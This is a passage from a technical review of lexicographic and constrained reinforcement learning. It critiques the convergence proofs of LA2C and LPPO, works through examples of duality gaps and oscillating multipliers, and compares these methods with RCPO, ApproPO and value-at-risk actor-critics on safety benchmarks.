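The test covered LA2C, LPPO and lexicographic versions of three value-based algorithms: Q-learning, Double Q-learning and Expected SARSA. The policy networks had one input per state and no hidden layers, so they worked much like lookup tables. Learning time grew sublinearly with the number of rewards, which Skalse and colleagues took as a sign that the algorithms can handle many objectives.

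The result is encouraging about speed, but it measures when learning became stable, not whether the agent had found the right policy. The problems had at most 512 states and known transition probabilities, so a planner could have computed the lexicographic optimum for comparison. Extra objectives may also have been easy to add because the problems were random. Exact ties are rare with random rewards, and the value-based algorithms treated actions as tied only if their values were within 1% of the best. If few actions were that close, the lower objectives had little influence on the policy and added little to learn. Counting episodes also leaves out the extra computation for each additional critic.

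The theory behind LA2C and LPPO is harder to apply when there are many objectives. Ten objectives need at least 21 step sizes of different orders. These can be powers of *t*, but the exponents must all lie between −1 and −1/2. If the exponents are evenly spaced, each step size is only about 39% larger than the next after a million updates, and $\beta^1$ is less than twice $\beta^2$. At that point the step sizes alone hardly favour the first objective over the second, so enforcing the order depends mostly on the multipliers.

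### Robustness as the second objective

*Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024) uses the two-objective version to train policies for use with faulty sensors. The first objective is the ordinary task reward, which may fall by up to a fixed amount δ. The second is robustness to errors in the observed state.

Let $N(y\mid s)$ be the probability that the sensors report state *y* when the true state is *s*. The agent chooses its action for the reported state, so its behaviour in the true state is an average:

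$$\pi_N(a\mid s)=\sum_y N(y\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid y)$$

Suppose a robot should turn left in one corridor and right in another. If its sensors mistake the first corridor for the second 10% of the time, it turns left there on only 90% of its visits. The resulting fall in expected return is the policy's robustness regret. The aim is to minimize this regret among policies whose return without sensor errors is within δ of the best.

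The difficulty is that nobody knows the real noise during training. Jarne Ornia and colleagues start from the fact that a policy with the same action probabilities in every state is immune to any noise, because mistaking one state for another changes nothing. They therefore train with an artificial noise, $\tilde N$, that leaves only such constant policies unchanged. One example is a sensor that reports every state with equal probability. The second objective is

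$$K_2(\theta)=-\frac12\sum_s\mu(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\tilde N}(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in state *s* in the long run. To improve this objective, the learner draws a state *y* from the artificial noise and moves the action probabilities in *s* slightly towards those in *y*.

A robot that ignores its sensors and always turns left gets a perfect robustness score of 0 but is useless for deliveries, so the task reward comes first. The slack limits how far the robot may go towards ignoring its sensors.

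The combined update is the same as before, with $\beta^1+\lambda_1\beta^2$ multiplying the task gradient and $\beta^2$ multiplying the robustness gradient. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that the tolerance usually goes to zero but that other choices are possible, such as 0.9 times the level reached. In the constraint as they write it, that choice would let the return fall to a tenth of its earlier level.

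The robustness score measures changes in behaviour, not lost reward. If a robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, a sensor error that makes it switch sides does no harm, but the score still counts it. The method may therefore use slack to make behaviour more uniform where errors don't matter. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that any policy the noise leaves unchanged has no robustness regret, but a policy the noise does change can also have none, since every policy has zero regret when the reward is the same everywhere.

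They also prove that the method keeps the convergence guarantee of the policy-gradient algorithm it builds on and limits the loss of task reward to δ. But their update includes the same $\beta^1$ term as Skalse and colleagues' update. If $\beta^2$ becomes negligible compared with $\beta^1$, the policy may return to the task optimum and leave the slack unused, as in the speed example. It would still meet the limit on lost reward, but it would gain less robustness than the slack allows. The ratio stays finite in a finite training run, so some of the robustness gain can remain. In simulated safety-critical tasks, the method did help policies withstand errors in the observed state.

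## What the convergence theorem establishes

In Theorem 3, the guarantee behind LA2C and LPPO, Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy-gradient algorithm finds an optimal policy for one objective, its lexicographic version finds a lexicographically optimal policy for any number of objectives. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a policy that is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters θ, the same form of training objective for every reward, and critics that converge when the policy is fixed.

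The theorem allows for some error, because networks can't represent every policy or value exactly. If $J_i(\theta)$ is the expected return for objective *i* and $\Theta_0$ is the set of all parameters, the permitted sets are

$$\Theta_i=\Big\{\theta\in\Theta_{i-1}:\;\max_{\theta'\in\Theta_{i-1}}J_i(\theta')-J_i(\theta)\le\varepsilon_i\Big\}$$

A policy is globally lexicographically ε-optimal if it belongs to the last set. In the local version, the maximum is taken only over parameters close to θ.

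This is the same recursion that defines total slack, so ε differs from an ordinary margin of error in that the true lexicographic optimum can fail to be ε-optimal. Suppose one route is worth (10, 8) for safety and parcels and another is worth (9.99, 50). The strict order selects the first. But if $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.02, both routes pass the safety test, and the best parcel score becomes 50. The first route is 42 below that score, so it is ε-optimal only if $\varepsilon_2$ is at least 42.

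### What the two corollaries add

The first corollary shows that LA2C converges to a local optimum. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and critics of the form $V_i(s)=w_i^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed list of features of the state. The features must be linearly independent, and no weighted sum of them may equal the same nonzero value in every state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other under every setting of the policy parameters $\theta$. A task that ends in a terminal state breaks this condition, unless the terminal state is treated as leading to the start of the next run.

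The second corollary guarantees a global optimum for LPPO. It applies when the policy and the action-value critics are two-layer neural networks and the critics can represent the action values of every policy. Under the corollary, ε vanishes as the networks become infinitely wide, provided the weight κ on PPO's divergence penalty is above 1.

One of its conditions is more restrictive than it looks. For any vector *z*, the state–action pairs that the agent visits must satisfy

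$$\Pr\big(|z^\top(s,a)|\le u\big)\le\frac{cu}{\|z\|}$$

for some constant *c* and every *u* > 0. The agent's visits therefore can't cluster near any plane through the origin. If a single pair has positive probability, one can choose *z* at right angles to it, and the left side stays positive as *u* shrinks to zero. Read literally, this excludes every problem with finitely many states, and every robot that always starts from the same depot.

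The condition on κ also seems too weak. The proof adapts a 2019 analysis of single-objective PPO, and bounds the loss after *N* rounds of training by

$$\frac{\ln|A|+M\sum_{n}(\kappa_n^{-2}+e_n)}{(1-\gamma)\sum_{n}\kappa_n^{-1}}$$

where *M* is a constant and $e_n$ is the networks' error, which shrinks as they get wider. If κ stays at 2 and the networks are perfect, the bound approaches *M*/(2(1 − γ)) rather than zero. It does fall to zero if κ grows like $\sqrt n$. The bound also applies to a policy drawn at random from the whole training run, not to the last one.

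### The proof, step by step

The proof covers the objectives in order. The first objective has no constraints, so the algorithm is the ordinary single-objective one and converges by assumption.

Suppose the earlier objectives have converged and training has reached objective *i*. The critics learn faster than the policy and the multipliers more slowly, so in the proof the critics count as converged and the multipliers as constant. With λ fixed, the policy updates therefore increase the Lagrangian $L_i(\theta,\lambda)$ until θ reaches a maximum, $\theta^*(\lambda)$.

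On the slower timescale, the multipliers move downhill on $L_i(\theta^*(\lambda),\lambda)$. The result is a saddle point, where no change in θ raises the Lagrangian and no change in λ lowers it. Finally, Skalse and colleagues use the duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues to show that the policy at the saddle point nearly solves the constrained problem.

The proof of that theorem uses a function *P*(ξ), the best return on the main objective when every bound rises by ξ. Paternain and colleagues show that *P* is concave by averaging the occupation measures of the best policies for two different values of ξ. Some policy has that average as its occupation measure, so its returns are the averages of the two policies' returns. The best policy for the average ξ must do at least as well, which makes *P* concave. Under Slater's condition, a standard result then gives a duality gap of zero.

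Miura and colleagues' two-route problem, where the routes have costs of (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the slack on the first cost is 0.3, shows why randomisation matters. When the policy can randomise between the routes, *P* is a straight line and the dual problem gives the correct second cost, 0.7, but requiring a deterministic choice leaves a duality gap of 0.3.

The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are known, or at least that there is only one set of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is positive when the probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to allow for the worst case, but closes when the uncertainty is removed.

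### The gap for neural networks

A network can only approximate most policies. Suppose that for every policy, some setting of θ gives action probabilities whose absolute errors add up to at most $\varepsilon_\theta$ in each state. Paternain and colleagues show that the agent's occupation measure is then off by at most $\varepsilon_\theta/(1-\gamma)$, and that the dual optimum falls short of the true constrained optimum by at most

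$$\big(B_0+\|\lambda_\xi\|_1\,B\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon_\theta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $B_0$ and *B* limit the size of the main reward and of the constrained rewards. The vector $\lambda_\xi$ holds the optimal multipliers after every bound has risen by $\xi=B\varepsilon_\theta/(1-\gamma)$. (Skalse and colleagues' version leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ) on the first term, apparently by mistake.)

With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and $\varepsilon_\theta$ = 0.001, ξ is 0.1. If the tolerance on safety is 0.3, raising the bound by 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.2. If the tolerance is 0.05, no policy can meet the raised bound. Paternain and colleagues note that the multipliers are then infinite, so the formula gives no information.

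The published lexicographic algorithm shrinks its tolerance to zero, so the tolerance eventually falls below ξ for any network of finite width. The only exceptions are networks that represent every policy exactly, or whose best policy falls short of the true optimum by about ξ. A wider network makes ξ smaller, but the tolerance still falls below it, so the formula doesn't establish that the error disappears with width under a strict order.

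A separate difficulty for LA2C is that the concavity argument uses mixtures of any two policies, however different, and a mixture may lie outside the neighbourhood in which LA2C's policy is a local optimum. A local version of the theorem would need its own argument.

### Adding objectives can create bad stationary points

When the policy climbs the Lagrangian, the proof needs it to reach a maximum rather than get stuck at some other stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Skalse and colleagues argue through a property called invexity. For a function *K* that one wants to maximise, it means that some vector function *g*, called the kernel, satisfies

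$$K(\theta')-K(\theta)\le g(\theta',\theta)^\top\nabla K(\theta)\quad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'$$

Every stationary point of an invex objective is a global maximum. The proof relies on three inferences: gradient ascent on the first objective succeeds, so that objective is invex; the other objectives have the same form, so they are invex too; and the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of the objectives, so it is also invex.

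The first inference is doubtful on its own. Gradient ascent on cos θ reaches a global maximum from every starting point except a minimum. Each minimum is a stationary point that isn't a global maximum, so cos θ isn't invex.

The last inference is false in general, because a sum of invex functions need not be invex. *Revisiting Invex Functions* (2025) gives a counterexample for minimisation. Reversing its signs to suit maximisation gives the functions $y^2-x$ and $x$. Neither has a stationary point, so both are invex. Their sum, $y^2$, is not invex, because its stationary points, where $y = 0$, are minima rather than maxima. The same paper proves that a sum is invex if the functions in it share a kernel, and *On invex functions with same η in single and multivalued nonsmooth optimization* (2025) studies how shared kernels relate to weighted sums of possibly nonsmooth functions. Skalse and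 colleagues don't construct a shared kernel in their proof.

Neither of those papers discusses reinforcement learning, and applying the objection to this theorem is original analysis, as is the repair that follows. The repair starts from an observation by Paternain and colleagues. If all objectives have the same discount factor, the Lagrangian is, apart from a constant, the return for a single combined reward:

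$$R_\lambda(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\sum_{j<i}\lambda_jR_j(s,a)$$

So if the single-objective algorithm succeeds for every bounded reward in the environment, it also succeeds for this one, and invexity is unnecessary.

The repair works for LA2C when all objectives share a discount factor. Its critics are linear and use the same features, so the weighted sum of the separate critics is the critic that A2C would learn for the combined reward. The repair also works when every objective is a long-run average. For LPPO, the combined objective is PPO's objective for the combined reward, with a larger divergence penalty. But each critic's error is multiplied by its multiplier λ, so the repair holds for fixed multipliers and weakens as they grow, which they can do without limit under a strict order.

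It doesn't work when the discount factors differ, which both corollaries allow. Suppose a robot decides at each step whether to leave a room, and leaving ends the run. Leaving earns 1 on the first objective, with γ = 0.5, and −1 on the second, with γ = 0.9. If the robot leaves with probability *p* at each step, the returns are

$$K_1=\frac{p}{0.5+0.5p},\qquad K_2=-\frac{p}{0.1+0.9p}$$

$K_1$ always rises with *p* and $K_2$ always falls, so gradient ascent on either one alone finds its optimum. But with λ = 1.2, the sum $K_2+1.2K_1$ is 0 at *p* = 0, about −0.33 at *p* = 0.15 and 0.2 at *p* = 1. A robot that starts with *p* below about 0.15 therefore learns never to leave, although leaving at once would give a higher sum.

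This breaks a step of the proof, but the conclusion may still hold. A robot that has already learned the first objective leaves at once, so it starts on the right side of the dip. But the global guarantee for LPPO seems to need either a common discount factor or a new argument.

### When the best policy jumps

The timescale step also has a hidden condition. The usual two-timescale theorem requires that a small change in the slow variable λ cause at most a proportionally small change in the fast variable's limit, $\theta^*(\lambda)$.

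The two-route problem violates this. Let *y* be the probability of taking the (1, 0) route. The best possible first cost is 0, so the tolerance τ requires *y* ≤ τ, and the Lagrangian is

$$L(y,\lambda)=-(1-y)+\lambda(\tau-y)=-1+\lambda\tau+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

For a fixed λ this is a straight line in *y*, so the best response is at one end or the other. With τ = 0.3 and a multiplier step size of ζ:

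| Multiplier | Best *y* | First cost | Second cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.7ζ |
| Exactly 1 | Any | *y* | 1 − *y* | (*y* − 0.3)ζ |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.3ζ |

The correct solution is *y* = 0.3, but the policy never settles there. With ζ = 0.1 and a start at 1.025, λ cycles through 0.995, 1.065, 1.035, 1.005, 0.975, 1.045, 1.015, 0.985 and 1.055, then returns to 1.025. Three of the ten values are below 1, so the agent takes the (1, 0) route three times in ten. The average of *y* over the cycle is therefore exactly 0.3, although no single policy has that value. If ζ shrinks over time, λ converges to 1, but the policy keeps switching.

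This calculation is original, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested essentially the same problem in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Of the two actions, one gave a reward of 1 and the other gave a constraint reward of 1, and the average constraint reward had to be at least 0.7. A standard method that updates the policy and the multiplier together oscillated instead of settling on the optimal probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

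A nearly optimal multiplier doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal policy. At λ = 0.999 the dual value is −0.6993 and at λ = 1.001 it is −0.6997, both within 0.001 of the optimum, −0.7. Yet the first multiplier gives a policy with more than three times the permitted cost, and the second gives one that uses none of the slack. Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem for their own algorithm bounds the dual value but not the policy's returns, so it doesn't rule out such policies.

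*Stochastic recursive inclusion in two timescales* (2015) extends the timescale theory to Lagrangian problems in which several solutions tie. This could justify the claim that λ converges to 1 here. But every value of *y* is a best response at λ = 1, so the multiplier's convergence doesn't determine the policy. The difficulty in the two-route problem is that both routes have the same combined reward at the optimal multiplier. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that lack of convexity doesn't explain why constrained problems are hard, since their duality gap is zero anyway.

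Ties like this are common. In a finite MDP, returns are linear in the occupation measures, so a policy has to randomise only where the Lagrangian has ties. The speed problem, in which a robot delivered $10x$ parcels with a safety score of $10-x^2$, is better behaved. Its safety score is curved, so the best response, $x = 5/\lambda$, changes smoothly with $\lambda$.

The alternation does not occur in the two-route problem under a strict order. With τ = 0, λ rises whenever *y* is positive and never falls. For any λ above 1, the policy stays at *y* = 0, the strict optimum. The published combined update also reaches *y* = 0, even with τ fixed at 0.3, because its weight on the first objective includes the growing ratio $\beta^1/\beta^2$. The alternation therefore affects users who want real slack and train one objective after another to get it.

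The strict order has a different problem in the speed example. The optimal multiplier grows without limit as τ falls to zero, so the saddle point in the proof doesn't exist at τ = 0. The robot still ends up at its safest speed, but only because the weight on safety keeps growing.

### Averaging

The oldest approach in constrained reinforcement learning is to accept the alternation and average over the policies, by saving every policy from training and picking one at random to run. Lu and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random pick.

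How much the second point matters depends on how often the agent picks a policy. If it picks again for every trip, the two-route mixture is indistinguishable from a single policy with *y* = 0.3. If it picks once and keeps that policy, there is a 30% chance that every trip will have a first cost of 1.

Averaging the parameters to save memory doesn't work in general, because the average parameters may not give the average policy. Suppose *y* = 1/(1 + $e^{-x}$), where *x* is a parameter, and *y* is 0.99 for 30% of training and 0.01 for the rest. The average of *y* is about 0.30, but the average of *x* gives *y* ≈ 0.14. Skalse and colleagues write the limit in their theorem as an average of θ, apparently over training steps. If θ converges, this average gives the final policy, but if θ keeps switching, it may give a policy that the agent never tried and that doesn't use the slack correctly.

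### Smoothing the response

A second reply removes the jump by rewarding the policy for randomness. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. If *h* is the weight on entropy, the best response in the two-route problem becomes

$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/h}}$$

This is a smooth curve, and *y* = 0.3 is now the unique best response to one multiplier, λ = 1 + 0.847*h*.

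A small *h* makes the curve steep. With *h* = 0.1, lowering λ by 0.01 from its correct value raises *y* from 0.30 to 0.32. With *h* = 0.01, the same error raises it to 0.54. A large *h* usually lowers return because it rewards randomness that the task doesn't need. The user therefore has to choose between distorting the objective with a large *h* and having to set λ very precisely with a small one.

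Lu and colleagues also add a term $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\lambda\|^2$ to the dual problem, which pulls the multipliers towards zero and speeds up their convergence but causes a small violation of the constraint. In the two-route problem, λ now settles where *y* − 0.3 = μλ, so μ = 0.01 gives *y* ≈ 0.31. They used this μ with *h* = 0.01 in their two-action test. Their method stopped oscillating, and its remaining error was negligible on their plot.

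The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current combined reward, using one or more policy-gradient updates, and adjusting the multipliers by the amount of violation. At the end, it fixes the multipliers and retrains from the initial policy to produce a single policy to deploy.

### How fast the last policy converges

Last-iterate results concern the final policy rather than an average. Ying and colleagues obtained one in 2022 with a method that accurately solves a regularised MDP for each new multiplier. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), Ding, Wei and colleagues updated the policy and multiplier together at comparable speeds. They believe theirs was the first such method with a finite-time guarantee. Müller and colleagues followed in 2024 with a method for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

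Lu and colleagues express these results as the number of policy-gradient evaluations that guarantee an error of ε:

| Method | Constraints | Evaluations | Extra work to halve the error | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | Accurate inner solution; coverage |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Coverage |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | Fixed number of steps |
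| Lu and colleagues, many policy updates per multiplier | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | Accurate inner solution |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update | Several | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | None of the above |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update, good start | Several | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times | Accurate solution of the first inner problem |

The figures are upper limits on the work, not measured speeds, and they omit constants and logarithmic factors. "Coverage" means that the agent must have some chance of starting in every state. A robot that always leaves from its depot does not meet this condition. Ding and colleagues have a second method, which uses the previous gradient to predict the next one. The work it requires grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but Lu and colleagues object that the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

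With *n* policy updates per multiplier and a good start, Lu and colleagues' exponent is $2+3/2^n$. It falls from 3.5 with one update to 2.75 with two and about 2.4 with three, so most of the gain comes from the first few updates. The 3.5 rate also holds for policies that use linear features, provided the features are expressive enough. The result doesn't cover neural networks of the kind in LPPO.

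Their two larger tests had only 21 and 25 states. In the second, an agent looked for treasure while avoiding landmines. The constraint required a safety return of 9.99 out of a maximum of 10, which is equivalent to a slack of 0.01 and so comes close to a strict order. Their method converged without oscillating. But every state was an equally likely start in both tests, so neither tested the case without coverage that the new theory allows.

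These results assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to exceed the bound by a positive amount *r*, and their constants depend on *r*. Lu and colleagues limit each multiplier to about 2/((1 − γ)*r*), which is about 2,000 when γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.01. Under a strict order *r* is zero, so the formula gives no finite limit. The rates can therefore apply to one stage of a problem with fixed slack and a common discount factor, but not to the strict order that the 2022 theorem concerns.

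### From one stage to the whole problem

The 2022 theorem gives no finite-time rate. It covers only the limit as the number of updates goes to infinity, with step sizes that separate very slowly when there are many objectives. Even a fast method for each stage wouldn't guarantee fast convergence overall, because errors carry over from one stage to the next. If the learned safety level is off by a small amount *e*, the best return on the next objective shifts by about λ*e*. In the speed problem with a slack of 0.01, λ is 50, so an error of 0.001 in the safety level changes deliveries by about 0.05. A third objective can change by far more, since a slightly different bound may force the agent onto another route.

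The theorem also gives no guarantee during training. Suppose training on the two-route problem's second objective starts with λ = 0, τ = 0.3 and step size ζ = 0.1, and the policy responds fully to each multiplier. The policy takes the route that violates the constraint for 15 updates before λ passes 1. With ζ = 0.001, it takes that route for 1,429 updates. A smaller step size makes the final multiplier more precise but leaves the agent in violation for longer.

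LA2C's guarantee is weakest for the highest-priority objective, because a local optimum of that objective can be arbitrarily far below the best policy, and all later objectives have to stay near the level it sets. For example, a robot that scores 7 for safety and 3 for parcels may satisfy the local definition of optimality even if another policy would score 10 and 20. The multipliers can't correct this, because they only protect the level the robot has already reached.

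## Comparison with constrained reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, the user fixes the bound $b$ on expected cost before training. A lexicographic learner instead sets the bound at $J_C^*+\delta$, the lowest attainable cost plus any slack. With two objectives, the problems are identical if the user knows $J_C^*$ and sets $b=J_C^*+\delta$.

Suppose a warehouse robot must pick one of three policies outright. Slow driving causes 2 collisions per 1,000 trips and delivers 50 parcels an hour. Steady driving causes 3 collisions and delivers 80 parcels, and fast driving causes 9 and delivers 85.

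| Rule | Most collisions allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound of 10 | 10 | Fast |
| Fixed bound of 3 | 3 | Steady |
| Fixed bound of 1 | 1 | None |
| Strict priority | 2 | Slow |
| Slack of 1 | 3 | Steady |

With a fixed bound of 1, the robot has no acceptable policy, which can't happen with slack. With a fixed bound of 10, reducing collisions below 10 has no benefit, so the robot drives fast, which adds 6 collisions and delivers 5 more parcels. A generous slack, such as 7, also selects fast driving, but the user at least knows how far the result can be from the safest policy.

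Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can take a short path through an unsafe region or a longer path around it. A weighted penalty selects a path that cuts through the region. A constraint can select either path, depending on the bound, and the lexicographic rule selects the safe one. A bound of zero also selects the safe path here, but only because a safe path exists. If every path crossed at least one metre of the unsafe region, no path would satisfy a bound of zero, while the lexicographic rule would select the shortest path that crossed only one metre.

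Skalse and colleagues recommend lexicographic learning for users who want a policy to be as safe as possible but don't know how safe the environment allows it to be. A fixed bound is better when the limit comes from outside, such as a regulator's maximum collision rate.

When a constrained problem has several constraints, there may be no policy that meets all the bounds, and the problem includes no rule for choosing which bound to relax. A priority order provides that rule, but the agent then has to solve a sequence of constrained problems.

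### The same multipliers with a different bound

LA2C and LPPO use Lagrange multipliers too, so the contrast with constrained learning is mainly about where the bound comes from. A standard constrained method updates its multiplier by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\zeta\,(J_C(\theta)-b)\}$$

Here $J_C(\theta)$ is the policy's expected cost. LA2C uses the same rule with $b=\hat c+\tau$, where $\hat c$ is the cost level that training has reached. Suppose the constrained method's bound is 10, the agent once reached a cost of 2, so $\hat c=2$, and its current cost is 6. With $\zeta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.2$, the constrained method lowers its multiplier by 0.4, while LA2C raises its multiplier by 0.38.

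When the multiplier reaches zero, the constrained method optimizes only reward, but LA2C continues to reduce cost even within the bound because its weight on cost also includes the growing ratio $\beta^1/\beta^2$.

### Reward constrained policy optimisation

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, the one closest to LA2C. RCPO subtracts the cost times a multiplier λ from the reward at each step and trains an ordinary actor-critic on the result. The critic learns fastest, then the actor, and λ changes slowest. RCPO has a single critic for the combined reward, which must relearn its estimates whenever λ changes. LA2C avoids this by using separate critics.

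RCPO can handle constraints that a critic can't learn directly, such as a limit on average motor torque. It trains the actor and critic using the discounted cost, but updates the multiplier using the actual constraint, measured over whole runs. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the constraint, provided every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. They don't prove that the policy earns the most reward possible within the constraint.

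They tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%, and compared it with PPO using fixed penalty weights. Each cell gives average torque, then reward:

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94 | 32.8% / 17 | 24.0% / 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% / 2,990 | 13.9% / 0 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% / 3,364 | 13.6% / 824 | 25.2% / 592 |

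The same fixed weight was too small for Swimmer and far too large for HalfCheetah, which supports adjusting the multiplier during training. But RCPO ended slightly above the limit on three of the six robots, including HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Walker2d, PPO met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO.

### ApproPO

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) introduced ApproPO, which Skalse and colleagues spell AproPO. The user specifies a convex region (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points), and the agent's average measurements, such as reward, cost and distance travelled, must lie inside it. ApproPO repeatedly adjusts weights on the measurements according to how far the results are from the region, then trains an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on the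 weighted sum. It keeps all the policies it has trained and picks one at random at the start of each run, so, like the averaging methods in constrained learning, it doesn't need a single policy to converge.

Apart from errors in training and measurement, the distance between the mixture's average measurements and the region shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after *T* rounds. If no policy can reach the region, ApproPO can report this. In practice it does so when training takes too long, so this report may be wrong if the problem is only hard.

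ApproPO doesn't maximise reward unless the user runs a binary search over the minimum reward. In a small grid world based on a Mars rover, Miryoosefi and colleagues required a failure probability of at most 0.2 and a reward of at least −0.17. They set the reward target just below what RCPO had achieved, so the test relied on already knowing what was attainable. ApproPO met both targets with about as many samples as RCPO. It could also enforce a limit on how unevenly the rover visited the squares, which RCPO can't do.

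### The value-at-risk actor-critic

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) limits the probability of a high total cost rather than the average cost. For example, the user can require the cost to stay under 10 in at least 95% of runs. The agent's state includes the remaining cost budget, so its policy can become more cautious as the budget runs out. A run fails if the budget is gone by the end, and the agent then receives a penalty of λ. In this example, each failed run raises λ by 0.95ζ and each successful run lowers it by 0.05ζ, where ζ is the step size, so λ is stable on average when one run in 20 fails.

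Chow and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy if some policy fails less often than the limit allows and the critic's error vanishes. Because the penalty comes only at the end of a run, the agent gets little information about which actions caused a failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) similarly notes that a safety reward given only at the end can make learning slow or unstable.

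The limit also doesn't account for how bad the worst runs are, since a cost of 11 and a cost of 1,000 both count as one failure. Chow and colleagues offer a second version that limits the average cost of the worst runs, but Skalse and colleagues tested only the version that limits the probability of failure.

### CartSafe, GridNav and Intersection

Skalse and colleagues ran each method ten times in three simulated environments:

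- CartSafe is the cart-and-pole task from their other tests, with a cost for leaving the safe region.
- In GridNav, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and pays a cost for entering unsafe squares. At each step there is a 10% chance that it moves in a random direction.
- In Intersection, a car has to cross a junction in dense traffic. It earns 10 for reaching its destination and pays 1 for each collision.

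The lexicographic methods minimised cost first and then maximised reward. They were LA2C, LPPO and LDQN, a neural-network version of lexicographic Q-learning. The other methods had these targets:

| Environment | RCPO: average cost | ApproPO: average reward and cost | Value-at-risk: cost in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | At most 10 | 90 to 350, and at most 10 | Under 10 |
| GridNav | At most 5 | 90 to 100, and at most 5 | Under 5 |
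| Intersection | At most 1 | 9 to 10, and at most 1 | Under 1 |

In CartSafe, every method except the value-at-risk actor-critic learned fairly safe policies. Among the safer methods, LDQN earned the most reward, roughly matching ordinary algorithms that ignored cost. RCPO and ApproPO came next. LA2C and LPPO earned the least, which Skalse and colleagues attribute to the two methods minimising cost more aggressively.

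That explanation is incomplete, because they also note that a CartSafe agent can earn high reward without ever leaving the safe region. A lexicographically optimal policy would do both. Safety therefore did not require the low reward of LA2C and LPPO, which had probably not finished learning the second objective. The growing weight on cost could have contributed by steadily reducing the reward's influence on the policy. LDQN wasn't optimal either, since its cart sometimes left the safe region.

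The results were quite different in GridNav, where LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and the value-at-risk method were about equally safe. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward. The value-at-risk method also earned a fairly high reward, while RCPO wandered around the grid and only sometimes reached the goal. ApproPO had low safety and low reward. LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the starting square.

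LDQN's policy may be what a strict order requires, even though it looks like a failure. If every route to the goal passes close to unsafe squares, a random move can push the agent onto one, so staying near the start could have the lowest expected cost. LDQN's tolerance was 5% of the best estimated value. If the lowest expected cost from some square was 0.2, for example, the tolerance there was only 0.01, which may have been too little to allow a trip to the goal.

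In that case, LA2C and LPPO earned their reward by departing from the priority order. Alternatively, LDQN may have learned badly, since the GridNav agents used networks with no hidden layers. Computing the lexicographic optimum with a planner would show which explanation is correct, but the published comparison doesn't include this computation.

In Intersection, every method had about as many collisions as a random agent, although they all learned to earn more reward. Among the safety-aware methods, LA2C and RCPO earned the most, roughly matching the algorithms that ignored cost.

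### How much the comparison shows

Skalse and colleagues conclude that lexicographic methods generally compare favourably with the state of the art in both learning speed and final performance. That is fair for the family as a whole, but no single lexicographic algorithm did well in every environment. LDQN did well in CartSafe but earned no reward in GridNav, while LA2C and LPPO earned high reward in GridNav but low reward in CartSafe. LA2C and RCPO are the most directly comparable because both train an actor-critic with learned multipliers. LA2C earned less reward than RCPO in CartSafe and more in GridNav, and the two performed similarly in Intersection.

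The constrained methods' results also depend on bounds that Skalse and colleagues chose by hand. RCPO with a bound of 10 gives an agent no incentive to reduce its cost from 9 to 1, so a lexicographic agent's lower cost is weak evidence about which algorithm learns better. Skalse and colleagues could have run RCPO with a range of bounds to measure how much reward it could earn at each level of cost. Or they could have set its bound at the lowest cost that any method reached, so that RCPO and the lexicographic methods were solving nearly the same problem.

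The methods had different definitions of success as well. These three imaginary CartSafe policies show how far the definitions can diverge:

| Costs across runs | Average cost | Meets RCPO's bound? | Meets the value-at-risk limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 in 80% of runs, 40 in the rest | 8 | Yes | No |
| 0 in 96% of runs, 500 in the rest | 20 | No | Yes |

Under a strict lexicographic order, the second policy is the best because it has the lowest average cost. ApproPO could return either of the first two, provided the reward was at least 90, and would not optimize reward beyond that. Ranking the methods by reward therefore puts ApproPO at a disadvantage.

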